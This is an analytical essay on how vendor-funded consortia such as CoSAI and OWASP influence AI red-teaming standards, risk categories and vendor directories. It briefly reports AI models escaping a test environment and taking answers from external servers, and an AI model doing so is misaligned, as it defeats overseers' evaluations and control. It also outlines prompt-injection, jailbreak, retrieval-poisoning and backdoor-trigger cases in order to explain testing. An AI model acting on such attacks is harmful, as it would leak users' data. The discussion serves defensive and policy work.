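# How Vendor-Funded Consortia Shape What Counts as Adequate AI Red Teaming

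## AI red teaming and the bodies that set its rules

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system, with its owner's consent, to find flaws before others do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US military used the term in the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union. Computer security later borrowed it. The large AI developers now test their models this way before release, and regulators have begun to treat the results as evidence about safety.

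Much of the guidance on how to red team AI systems comes from consortia, bodies through which several organisations jointly produce standards, guidance or tests. They rely on fees, sponsorship or donated staff time. Many of the companies that fund them also sell red teaming or build the systems being tested, so they have a stake in what counts as adequate testing.

### What "enough" could mean for one chatbot

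Suppose a retailer has a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and addresses and reads customers' e-mails. A red team might ask it for a stranger's address, then claim to be that stranger, then e-mail a complaint containing a hidden instruction to forward the last ten orders to a particular account. Security people call the hidden instruction a prompt injection. If the chatbot follows the instruction, the team has found a flaw that the retailer can fix. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a nearly identical example to explain a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might attack or misuse it, and the harm that could follow.

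If the team finds nothing, how much that should reassure the retailer depends on what the team tested and how much effort it made, which the result alone does not show. A team that only typed into the chat window never tried the e-mail route, and it may not have been asked to look for insulting replies or invented refund rules. Effort also varies widely. Feffer and colleagues compared six public exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Crowdworkers and visitors to a hacker conference spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the company exercises lasted six or seven months before release. People in a hurry went back to whatever was easy to break, which can leave harder attacks untried.

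Testers' access and expertise also matter. An outsider who can only send messages learns less than a tester who can switch off the chatbot's filters, and a database specialist will look for different weaknesses than a fraud investigator will. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, for example whether the chatbot fails if it gives away a postcode but not the street, or if it leaks an address once in two thousand attempts.

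Hoda Heidari, one of Feffer's co-authors, turned choices like these into a list at a workshop held to help NIST, the US standards agency, write its guidelines. The list appears in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Before the exercise, organisers should state the system version, threat model, success criteria and team make-up. They should then record the time, access and instructions testers had, and whether those resources resemble a real attacker's. Afterwards they should decide who may read and verify the report. For tests against the most capable attackers, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends financial incentives that reward thorough discovery over minimal effort.

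### Rival definitions

Red teamers start with an adversary's goal and look for any way to reach it. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a computer system and exploit its weaknesses. A benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of prompts and counts the bad answers. An audit checks a system or an organisation against written criteria.

In practice people confuse these kinds of testing and call most of them "red teaming". Benchmarks lack adaptive testing, in which the attacker changes method in response to the defence. Nvidia's Garak, a benchmark-style tool that CSET includes in its survey of red teaming tools, runs a prepared collection of attacks regardless of how the target responds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how automated methods like this have made red teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking.

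Published definitions of AI red teaming differ on basic matters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and listed harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. Under that wording, a chatbot that is rude to customers with foreign names has a flaw. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told NIST that red teaming prompts look like ordinary language, unlike the garbled strings that some researchers use to trick models. That description would exclude much of what Garak does. CSET stresses an interactive process in which testers learn as they go, which would exclude a single automated scan with either kind of prompt.

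Google complained to NIST that people use "red teaming" as a catch-all, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has acknowledged that the term lacks clarity. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that red teaming without agreed scope or criteria can become a performance. Whoever defines the term therefore also influences what counts as adequate red teaming.

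### From money to assessors

A consortium can shape practice in five steps: it raises money, finds authors, defines categories, issues a mark and approves assessors. Many stop after defining categories. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a good example of the early steps because its rules are public.

A sponsor is a company that pays a consortium or project, usually for visibility, whether or not it gets a vote. CoSAI started in 2024 with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as its top-tier sponsors, and its other founders included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition*. By February 2026 the top tier also included Meta and the security vendors Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, according to *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) by OASIS Open, the non-profit standards body that hosts the coalition.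 Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2021), every sponsor may appoint one voting member of the governing board, which approves official releases and chooses the editors. The board must also seat at least one expert from among the contributors.

Companies can influence standards without a vote by helping to write them. Anyone may contribute to an OASIS project, but writing standards takes months, and most people who can spend that long are paid by their employers to do it. Under the charter of the OpenAPI Initiative, a software standards project outside AI, membership gives no right to steer the technical work, and influence comes through contribution. A company can also contribute finished work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) mentions that Google might contribute parts of its in-house security framework, and in February 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) announced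 that Cisco had donated Project CodeGuard, a project on securing AI-written code. Such a donation may be the best material available, but it also means that everyone else starts by editing the donor's draft.

A funder probably gains the most for the least effort through the choice of risk categories. CoSAI's charter covers prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data, but leaves out bias, hallucination, hateful content and malware generation. A security group has good reasons to keep to security, and the charter states this limit openly. But a retailer could complete a CoSAI checklist without testing whether its chatbot invents refund rules. Under OASIS rules, a project may clarify or narrow its binding scope after formation but may not widen it.

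Vocabulary shapes red teaming more slowly. Once buyers ask for tests against a named list of risks, sellers build for that list. AISF, a small would-be standards body, pitches this influence to prospective board members: "Your architectural decisions become industry defaults." This is advertising, not evidence that AISF has such influence, but it shows what the organisers think makes a seat valuable.

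Product mapping is the practice of matching each category to tools that claim to cover it. CSET points out that every tool has a threat model built in. A tool that tricks an assistant into e-mailing secrets will not show whether the same assistant might destroy files unprompted. If a guide lists that tool under "data leakage", a buyer can easily assume it covers every kind of leak. This can happen even if the vendor has no vote, as long as its product fits the heading. CSET's survey covered 23 tools and related resources, and more than half had an AI model judge the target's answers. The survey found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgments were.

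Some consortia go on to issue a certification mark, a seal, badge or grade showing buyers that a product, firm or system met a stated standard. A person or firm called an assessor checks whether the standard was met. Very often the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as client-paid assessment. A lenient assessor may then win more business than a strict one. A lax mark can also suffer from adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy applicants are the most likely to seek the mark and it comes to signal risk.

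The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, is adding an annex on catastrophic risk to its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) gives the timetable. From June to September 2026, the alliance plans to word the controls so that an auditor can check them. It then plans to develop validation methods by December, and to run pilot assessments and train assessors in the first half of 2027. In the second half of 2027, it plans to tie the annex to STAR for AI, its assurance programme. The alliance would then have a role in the controls, the training and the assurance mark. However, according to the alliance's own page, the money for the annex comes from a grant by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, rather than from a company with a product to certify.

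### Telling a bad outcome from a suspicious arrangement

None of this proves that a consortium serves its sponsors. A rule-making body is captured when it comes to serve those it judges or depends on over those it is meant to protect. Having vendors on the board is a reason to look for capture. Better evidence would be a requirement dropped after sponsors objected, with no technical reason given, or a category added to the list because a sponsor sold the remedy. Adopting a costly test against sponsors' wishes, or publishing results that embarrassed them, would be evidence against capture.

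Organizations have different interests in the rules for red teaming. Feffer and colleagues found that when NIST asked for comments on red teaming, small companies often sent something close to a sales pitch. Google wanted external red teams required only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety pressed for external red teamers. Google may be right about feasibility, but a standard it wrote would probably differ from one written by Mozilla or the Center for AI Safety.

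Checklist drift occurs when the items that are easiest to list, automate and pass gradually replace a test's purpose. It can happen without any bad motive. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming practitioners, describes a team that worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which limited the harms it could assess. Signs of drift would include a list that stays the same while attacks change, or pass rates that climb while outsiders break in as often as before. If testers regularly report problems that are not on the list, and the list then changes, the process is keeping drift in check.

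Assurance quality is how well a favourable assessment predicts that a system is safe or secure. Measuring it requires comparing systems that passed with systems that did not, using later breaches or an independent retest. Fewer failures among the systems that passed would be evidence that the assessment predicts safety or security. No difference would be evidence against it, and more failures would suggest adverse selection.

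Some of this is calculable in advance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Let $p_u$ be the rate of harmful answers if the system is unsafe and $p_s$ the rate if it is acceptable. After $n$ independent prompts with no harmful answer, the odds that the system is unsafe shrink by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

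AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, the odds that its harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. The odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by less than a quarter. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response cannot halve the odds of a given harm rate relative to half that rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A retailer whose chatbot holds a million conversations a year would care about leaks rarer than that.

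Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, concludes that using skilled attackers is better than lengthening the list of test prompts. If an adaptive campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. If the campaign broke 90% of both kinds of system, its failure would provide no evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative. Applying the formula to a real red team requires estimating how often it succeeds against safe and unsafe systems, which a buyer cannot do from a badge that reports only "passed".

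### The case for letting industry write the rules

The people who know how AI systems break mostly work for companies that build, attack or defend them. A standard written without them would risk testing for outdated attacks. Industry groups can also move fast. The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026 and had a draft scheme for sharing incidents out for comment by 4 August, though the draft would still need much more work to become a working standard.

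Consortia often publish their work for free. CoSAI releases its documents and code under open licences, so small firms can use them without paying and critics can read them in full. ISO, the international standards organisation, by contrast, charges for most of its standards. Shared rules also make red teaming somewhat more disciplined. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues that common frameworks turn it from clever hacking into measurement, with a record linking each test to the repair that followed.

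The work also needs funding, and public money has not removed the need for industry's help. NIST's AI safety consortium had more than 200 member organisations, including companies, by early 2024. The British government has started a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

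The strongest argument for a vendor-funded standard may be the record of red teaming without a shared one. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, every team found problematic behaviour, but no developer held back its model because of it. Only half the reports gave examples of the problems, and none gave the full cost of the exercise. Even an imperfect standard from vendors could easily improve on that, provided that buyers do not treat meeting it as proof that a model is safe.

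### Bodies active in 2026

Besides CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, two newcomers drew attention in the summer of 2026. One was the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken answers from Hugging Face's servers. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Members also contributed code, including Microsoft's red teaming toolkit PyRIT.

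The alliance's SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) guidelines propose confidential reporting of incidents and near misses but set no standard for red teaming. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), they recommended that no single vendor control the findings, and they allowed for SAFE to publish reusable tests later. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the alliance, and welcomed its move in September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects.

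The AI Trust and Security Consortium raises a similar question, though the evidence is thinner. The vendor Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) introduced it as independent and peer-governed. Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy, describes a group of at most 50 security and technology leaders that excludes vendors' sales pitches. A vendor's press release does not show that the vendor controls the consortium, but it is a reason to ask about the consortium's funding and voting rules.

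| Body | Who funds or backs it | What it publishes | Does it issue a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Over 120 member organisations; Nvidia initiated it, the Linux Foundation hosts it | Open-source security tools; the SAFE draft | No; SAFE is a reporting scheme |
| AI Trust and Security Consortium | Trust3 AI announced it | Plans for reference architectures, control frameworks and governance models | None in the launch plans |
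| Coalition for Secure AI | Sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Zscaler | Free guidance, risk taxonomies and code | None in its charter |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Member companies; a Coefficient Giving grant for the catastrophic risk annex | AI Controls Matrix | Yes, through STAR for AI |

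## The OWASP GenAI Security Project: sponsors, risk categories and red teaming guides

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on securing software. Its best-known publication is a list of the ten worst risks to web applications. In 2023 Steve Wilson, now chief AI and product officer at the security vendor Exabeam, founded a similar list for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The effort expanded to include working groups and guides, and in March 2025 the foundation renamed it the GenAI Security Project and made it a flagship project (OWASP, 2025). According to OWASP (2026), the project had more than 30,000 members by September 2026, though that figure counts people who joined on LinkedIn. Hundreds of experts contributed to the latest list.

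The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes a set of risk categories, a manual for testing against them, advice on hiring testers and a directory of products sorted by risk. Security companies help fund this work, and some of their employees help write it. The project does not certify red teaming firms, so buyers who want an accredited tester must look elsewhere, for example to CREST, a membership body that accredits penetration testing firms.

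### Ten risks, ranked mostly by vote

The 2026 list puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its job requires). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (running up the owner's computing bill), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. These categories would give a retailer a reason to test whether its chatbot invents refund rules, which is misinformation, but not whether it insults customers.

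Until 2026 the ranking rested on practitioners' judgment. The software security vendor ReversingLabs reported that for the new edition the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The community vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

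Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but incident records alone would have put it outside the top ten. According to CyberSaint, OWASP attributes this gap to years of work on defences, which have kept successful attacks down. That may well be right, and public databases probably miss many injections that victims never notice. But the same explanation would fit almost any risk that experts fear and that is absent from the records. Comparing incident rates in defended and undefended applications would be a better test. For now, prompt injection's top ranking depends on votes from a community that includes companies selling protection against it.

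For misinformation, the gap runs in the other direction. The security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that practitioners underrate it relative to the incident data, and that its rise of two places is "probably still conservative". People with a security background might rate attacks above accidental errors even if they had nothing to sell. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and for that risk the vote matched the incident data.

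In December 2025 the project published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model plans and takes actions through other software. According to OWASP, its expert review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, so vendors were not the only reviewers.

### What sponsors pay and what they get

The sponsorship programme began in November 2024. OWASP (2024) named eleven initial sponsors: Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Synack, Mend.io, Securiti, HiddenLayer, Prompt Security, PromptArmor, Lasso Security, Lakera and Pangea Security. All eleven sell security products or services. The foundation gives the project only limited resources, and sponsors' money helps fund operations, outreach and education. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* also lists research on red teaming language models among the work that sponsorship supports.

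The annual price depends on the size of the company, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*:

| Company | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Start-up with under $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

If every founding sponsor bought one of these packages, the eleven would together pay between $82,500 and $385,000 a year. Each would pay less than a typical American security engineer's salary. A sponsor gets its logo in each asset the project produces, a page on the website, badges for its own marketing, joint webinars and discounts on events. The project's advice on choosing a red teaming vendor may therefore include vendors' logos.

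OWASP says that "sponsorship does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased," and nothing in its published sponsor benefits contradicts this. On paper, OWASP gives its funders less power than the Coalition for Secure AI, whose sponsors get board votes.

More sponsors have joined since. OWASP (2025) announced nine in April 2025, among them Trend Micro, ByteDance and SplxAI, which sells automated red teaming. Eight more followed in March 2026, including F5, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust and Straiker. By then, larger companies had bought five earlier sponsors: Zscaler bought SPLX (formerly SplxAI), CrowdStrike bought Pangea, F5 bought CalypsoAI, Check Point bought Lakera, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security.

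OWASP (2026) presented these deals as a sign of the "foundational role" its frameworks had played in the AI security market. The deals show that large security companies wanted AI security products, but the companies might have wanted them without any OWASP list. The deals can also raise the project's income a little. A sponsor that is acquired must pay the rate for the combined company, so a start-up's Silver fee would rise from $7,500 to $15,000 if a firm with more than 1,000 employees bought it.

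### The AI Exchange and official standards

OWASP also hosts the AI Exchange, a separate project with its own sponsors and more than 200 pages of advice on AI security. The benefits listed on its sponsorship page include the chance to "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations."

The Exchange claims ongoing collaboration and alignment with ISO/IEC, the international standards organisations, and with CEN/CENELEC, their European counterparts. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. If they adopted wording from the Exchange, that wording could acquire legal weight that an ordinary OWASP guide lacks.

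It is less clear that paying makes a difference. OWASP tells would-be contributors that anyone may suggest edits to the Exchange for free, and that people who want to become authors can apply to join a closed discussion channel. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, there are more than 170 authors, chosen from researchers, practitioners, vendors and others. The sponsorship page may be advertising something that non-sponsors already have. If sponsors do get extra access to standards work, that access would be worth much more than a logo.

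The Exchange has few sponsors so far. Straiker, which also sponsors the GenAI project, is at the Gold level. Casco, which tests AI applications and agents, and AI Security Academy, a training company, are at Silver.

### Inside the Red Teaming Guide

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers bias, toxic language and hallucination as well as security, and it treats NIST's publications as the main authority on scope. In one of its examples, a tester asked a car maker's Japanese chatbot in English about the legal blood alcohol limit, and the chatbot wrongly applied the law of English-speaking countries. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so a test limited to security would probably have missed the problem.

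The guide divides testing into four phases:

- Model evaluation examines the model in isolation. Testers look for bias, leaks of training data and weakness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.
- Implementation evaluation covers the filters and instructions around the model and the documents it retrieves. A tester might plant a false refund policy in the retailer's document store.
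- System evaluation extends to the surrounding software, including its suppliers' code and what happens when another program acts on the model's output.
- Runtime evaluation looks at people and other AI components. Testers check, for example, whether staff trust the chatbot too readily or whether it takes decisions that need a human.

Each phase has a checklist, and the one for model evaluation alone has 68 items in eight groups. Some are concrete, such as trying to recover the chatbot's hidden instructions. Others, such as "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities" and "Testing undefined behaviors", have no clear point of completion. A tester could tick them after an hour or reasonably never tick them, so a completed checklist is weak evidence of how much testing was done. OWASP acknowledges that it lists techniques without full methods, but it also suggests that the list might be enough for many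 organisations, which seems optimistic for teams new to red teaming.

The guide's metrics have a similar weakness. OWASP suggests showing the red team's value to the company by counting the tests completed each week by topic, the prompts analysed, the tokens (pieces of text) processed and the guardrail policies. All of these can grow without anyone learning anything. A team could repeat the same thousand failed jailbreaks every week and report steady output. Counting guardrail policies also rewards a company for adding guardrails, which several sponsors sell, even if they stop no attacks. The same appendix has better measures, including the share of attacks that succeed and the share that the defences detect.

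The guide is much stronger on pass/fail thinking. OWASP warns that a model can pass most tests in a set of automated tools and still be insecure, because it might fail others. A model can also fail because the tests were built for a different kind of model. People therefore need to check the tools' verdicts. CSET argues that a team's choice of tools enables some tests and rules out others, so passing a fixed set of attacks does not predict resistance to adaptive testing.

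The same prompt can fail once and succeed later, which further complicates the results. OWASP recommends repeated attempts and mentions flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 tries, though only as an example. It plans to add guidance on thresholds later. If the retailer's chatbot leaks an address once in 2,000 attempts, 15 tries would catch the leak less than 1% of the time.

Because results are a matter of degree and models keep changing, OWASP recommends assessments at least weekly if possible. This is sensible advice, but it also suits companies that sell continuous testing by subscription better than consultancies that send a small team for two weeks.

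### The guide's tools and authors

The guide's list of red teaming tools shows little favouritism towards sponsors. Most of its 30 entries are open source, including NIST's Dioptra, Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's Garak. Only one of the eleven inaugural sponsors, Prompt Security, has a tool on the list. That tool appears twice under different names, with both entries pointing to the same code. The duplication looks more like hurried editing than favouritism, since the list also includes Gymnasium, a general library for training AI systems by trial and error.

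The appendix on monitoring links to a product from Lakera, another inaugural sponsor. The tool list already included SplxAI's product in January 2025, three months before the company became a sponsor. Its chief executive then spoke of helping to "define the standards that will guide this technology". OWASP invites companies to propose their own tools for later versions.

The authors are harder to assess because the guide names 27 contributors and four reviewers without giving their employers. OWASP's *Red Teaming* identifies one contributor, Jason Ross, as a product security principal at Salesforce, which builds AI products. Wilson, one of the reviewers, works at Exabeam. Knowing the employers of two people is far too little to estimate how many of the 31 work for companies that sell testing or defence products. OWASP could fix this by listing each person's employer.

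The guide also lists more than 100 supporters, which lend resources and expertise to the project. They include HackerOne and Giskard, which sell AI testing, but also likely buyers, such as FedEx and the bank BBVA, and several universities. The project therefore has support from well beyond its sponsors, although the list does not show how much any company's staff wrote.

### Advice on choosing a red teaming vendor

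In early 2026 the project published its Vendor Evaluation Criteria to help buyers of AI red teaming tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. The document covers both consultancies and automated tools, and it separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones in which agents use tools or work together.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the green and red flags for judging vendors. A good vendor can reproduce attacks that unfold over several messages, designs tests that turn up new problems, and has people verify the most serious findings. It can also test systems that remember earlier sessions, and it explains what a technical failure would mean for the business. Red flags include passing off a stock library of jailbreaks as original work, promising one-click testing or complete coverage, ignoring the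 actions an agent takes, and refusing to explain how scores are calculated.

Every criterion gives some sellers an advantage. The likely winners and losers below are inferences from what each criterion demands.

| Criterion | Probably helps | Probably hurts |
|---|---|---|
| New findings, with human checks on serious ones | Consultancies with skilled testers | Fully automated scanners |
| Repeat tests during software development, with exact replay of attacks | Testing platforms | Small consultancies without their own software |
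| Tests of memory, tool use and groups of agents | Firms specialising in agents | Firms that test only a model's answers |
| Software the client can run on its own machines | Vendors with installable products | Cloud-only start-ups |
| No stock jailbreak libraries presented as original | Firms with attack research teams | Resellers of public prompts |
| No one-click or complete-coverage claims | Firms that state their limits | Firms that sell on convenience |
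| Scores that buyers can reproduce | Tools with open methods | Vendors with secret scoring formulas |

Several of these criteria would embarrass vendors, which counts against the idea that OWASP simply writes what sellers want. This evidence is inconclusive, because established companies can profit from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. A sponsor with its own research team loses nothing when OWASP tells buyers to avoid stock jailbreaks. The demand for transparent scores probably harms vendors as a group the most, since, as Help Net Security points out, many AI security products rely on scores that only sound scientific.

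The German penetration testing firm usd (2026), in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"*, found the document useful but objected to its strong focus on automated tools. The firm sells testing by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in that objection. Its objection to the document's two classes of system is easier to check. The retailer's chatbot would probably count as simple because it answers customers, yet it also looks up orders and reads e-mails from strangers. A buyer who relied on the label might skip tests that the chatbot needs. usd also remarked that German-speaking buyers would use the term "penetration test" for most of the services the document describes.

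The AI Exchange has a tougher rule in OWASP's *AI security testing*, which tells testers to set minimum coverage in advance and report every category of threat they left untested, because "coverage gaps are findings". A vendor that followed this advice would have to give each client a list of what it had not tested, and the retailer would learn far more from that list than from a badge.

### From risk category to product label

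OWASP's Solutions Landscape connects its risk lists to products a company can buy. OWASP (2024) released the first version in October 2024, along with other guides. The landscape grew from fewer than 30 products in that version to nearly 200 by 2026, according to ReversingLabs. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) sorts products by the development stage in which a company would use them and by the Top 10 risks they address. A separate edition covers red teaming.

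Scott Clinton, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the landscape was "free of vendor bias", but companies can submit their own products through a form. OWASP reviews the entries "for accuracy" and rejects any that mention competitors. It does not mention testing the products in its instructions.

Entries in OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* can include codes for the risks a product covers, such as LLM01:25 for the first risk on the 2025 list, but companies use these codes unevenly. Apex Security AI, a monitoring product, has all ten codes from each of the 2023 and 2025 lists. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, has only the code for prompt injection, although it can test for much more. Buyers who search by risk will therefore tend to find the companies that claimed the most coverage. The directory includes a notice that a listing is not an endorsement, but the red teaming vendor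 Mindgard (2025) advertised its listing as being "recognized" by OWASP.

Mapping tests to risk categories can also make an irrelevant test look relevant. *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, a user's post about Promptfoo, pairs OWASP's categories with the tool's automated tests. For training data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, the post lists tests for hallucination and misinformation. Models hallucinate even when they haven't been poisoned, and a poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a trigger phrase. The tests therefore provide very little evidence about poisoning, but a report based on this mapping would still include a result for it.

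Vendors build on the categories too. Fujitsu uses OWASP's mappings to develop its scanners for language models and agents. *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (Dror, 2026), published by the inaugural sponsor Lasso, presents Lasso's product as "an Implementation of the OWASP Vision".

There is less evidence about contracts. The vendor GLACIS publishes a questionnaire for companies buying AI products, which labels defences against prompt injection "OWASP #1". If a buyer attached the seller's answers to a contract, the OWASP category would become part of the seller's contractual commitments. Some contracts already require red teaming without relying on OWASP's list. For example, the Red Teaming Guide cites Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims, which requires those customers to carry out red teaming.

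Compliance is the easiest way for the project to influence what counts as adequate red teaming. The 2026 Top 10 maps to NIST's guidance, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses). The project has also released a "crosswalk" between its own guidance and other security and compliance frameworks. Companies can use these mappings to file one test result under several frameworks, which saves work but can make a narrow test look like broad coverage.

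John Sotiropoulos, who led the project's work on standards, doubted the value of this mapping exercise. In a note in the proposal for the red teaming work (Sankar and Dunn, 2024, in *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*), he wrote, "Few people except those compiling compliance documentation or vendor reports use mappings," and instead proposed a guide to how the standards fit together.

### Sponsors, authors or ordinary agreement

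There is little sign that the red teaming plans changed once sponsors' money arrived, as they probably would have if the money had shaped the work. Sankar and Dunn wrote their proposal in June 2024, five months before the sponsorship programme began, and it already included the guide's division into security, safety and trust and plans for metrics and tools. The first landscape also came out shortly before the programme, and the guide's tool list includes only one inaugural sponsor. Together, these facts make the case for influence through sponsorship weak. Still, some sponsors were involved before they paid. Prompt Security, for example, described itself as a supporter from the start.

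Vendors more plausibly influence the project through authorship. The 2024 proposal already included a plan to draw on vendors' products, and the guide's tool list came partly from its authors' experience. NeuralTrust and Capsule call themselves contributors as well as sponsors, and Straiker's chief architect is also an active contributor. Influence can also come through donated work. In September 2026 the project announced, without naming the donor, that it had received an Agent Control Standard, which gives guidance for enforcing limits on agents as they run.

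OWASP has faced this problem before. In 2017, a dispute led it to withdraw a category that a vendor had proposed for its web list. For the GenAI project, most of the evidence shows only that vendors had a chance to influence the text. The exception is the landscape, which consists largely of the sellers' own claims.

Agreement among experts could explain much of the rest. People with nothing to sell would probably also warn about prompt injection, leaked data and agents with too much power. The guide's scope comes largely from NIST, and the incident data support the rise of excessive agency. The Coalition for Secure AI also covers prompt injection and poisoned data, but it is a poor independent check because Snyk and Trend Micro have sponsored both it and the OWASP project. The public officials who reviewed the agentic list are a better check.

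The project's account of red teaming has changed in a way that agreement among experts explains less easily. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, a short introduction on its website, calls resistance to prompt injection "the foundational test for any LLM deployment". It then lists tests for jailbreaks, excessive agency, data extraction and attacks that spread between agents. These tests leave out bias and hallucination, which the 2025 guide covers at length. The shorter list suits security vendors, but security specialists might also write it from habit when they have only a page. If OWASP named the drafters and their employers, outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right.

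## The OWASP Top 10 of 2017: a category proposed by a vendor and withdrawn

When a dispute broke out in April 2017 over OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for web applications, outsiders did know who had written it. Jeff Williams wrote the first edition, published in 2003, and Dave Wichers led the project. Williams was also co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sells software that detects and blocks attacks on applications. When Contrast became a premier corporate member in January 2015, OWASP (2015) introduced Williams as a co-founder of both organisations. Corporate members supplied a third of OWASP's funding at the time.

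### A new category in the April draft

The dispute concerned the first release candidate for the 2017 edition, a draft that OWASP published for comment. *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017) added two categories. Underprotected APIs, meaning weak security in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was tenth, and Insufficient Attack Protection was seventh (A7).

Most applications reject an invalid input and let the sender try again. Under A7, that would count as a weakness because an attacker could keep probing until something worked. The application should instead recognise the attack and respond, for instance by blocking the sender, and its owner should be able to patch it quickly. Williams and Wichers suggested three technologies: web application firewalls (WAFs), which filter traffic before it reaches the application; runtime application self-protection (RASP), which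 works from inside the application; and AppSensor, a free OWASP project. Contrast sold a RASP product called Contrast Protect.

The draft drew on 11 datasets covering more than 50,000 applications. Contrast supplied one, and Aspect Security, a consultancy that had led work on the list since 2003, supplied another. Williams and Wichers wrote that the data showed most applications lacked basic attack protection, but critics replied that no statistics supported A7. The blogger raesene (2017), who defended the category in *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts*, partly conceded the point. Scanners report the flaws they find, but none reports that the target failed to block the scan. raesene very rarely saw active protection in use, but offered this only as an anecdote.

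Critics also traced A7 to Contrast. In *OWASP Top 10 2017 draft released*, juerkkil (2017) wrote that the company had lobbied for it, citing a post by the security researcher James Kettle. The lobbying claim is secondhand, but there was a conflict of interest regardless of who first suggested A7, because one of the draft's two authors was an executive of a company that sold a remedy.

### Why a missing defence is worth money

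OWASP wrote the Top 10 to raise awareness, but companies also use it as a benchmark or a requirement. Williams and Wichers wrote that the payment card industry's security standard and the US Federal Trade Commission, among others, refer to it. According to TechBeacon, makers of vulnerability scanners use its categories to classify the flaws their products find.

Suppose a bank requires a supplier's application to pass a test against the Top 10. The supplier's programmers could fix SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, by rewriting the faulty code. If the application lacked attack protection, they would have to add it rather than correct existing code. They could build their own detection, perhaps with AppSensor, but TechBeacon expected compliance to be very difficult without a product such as a WAF or RASP. The application could therefore fail for lacking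 such a product even if the tester could not break in.

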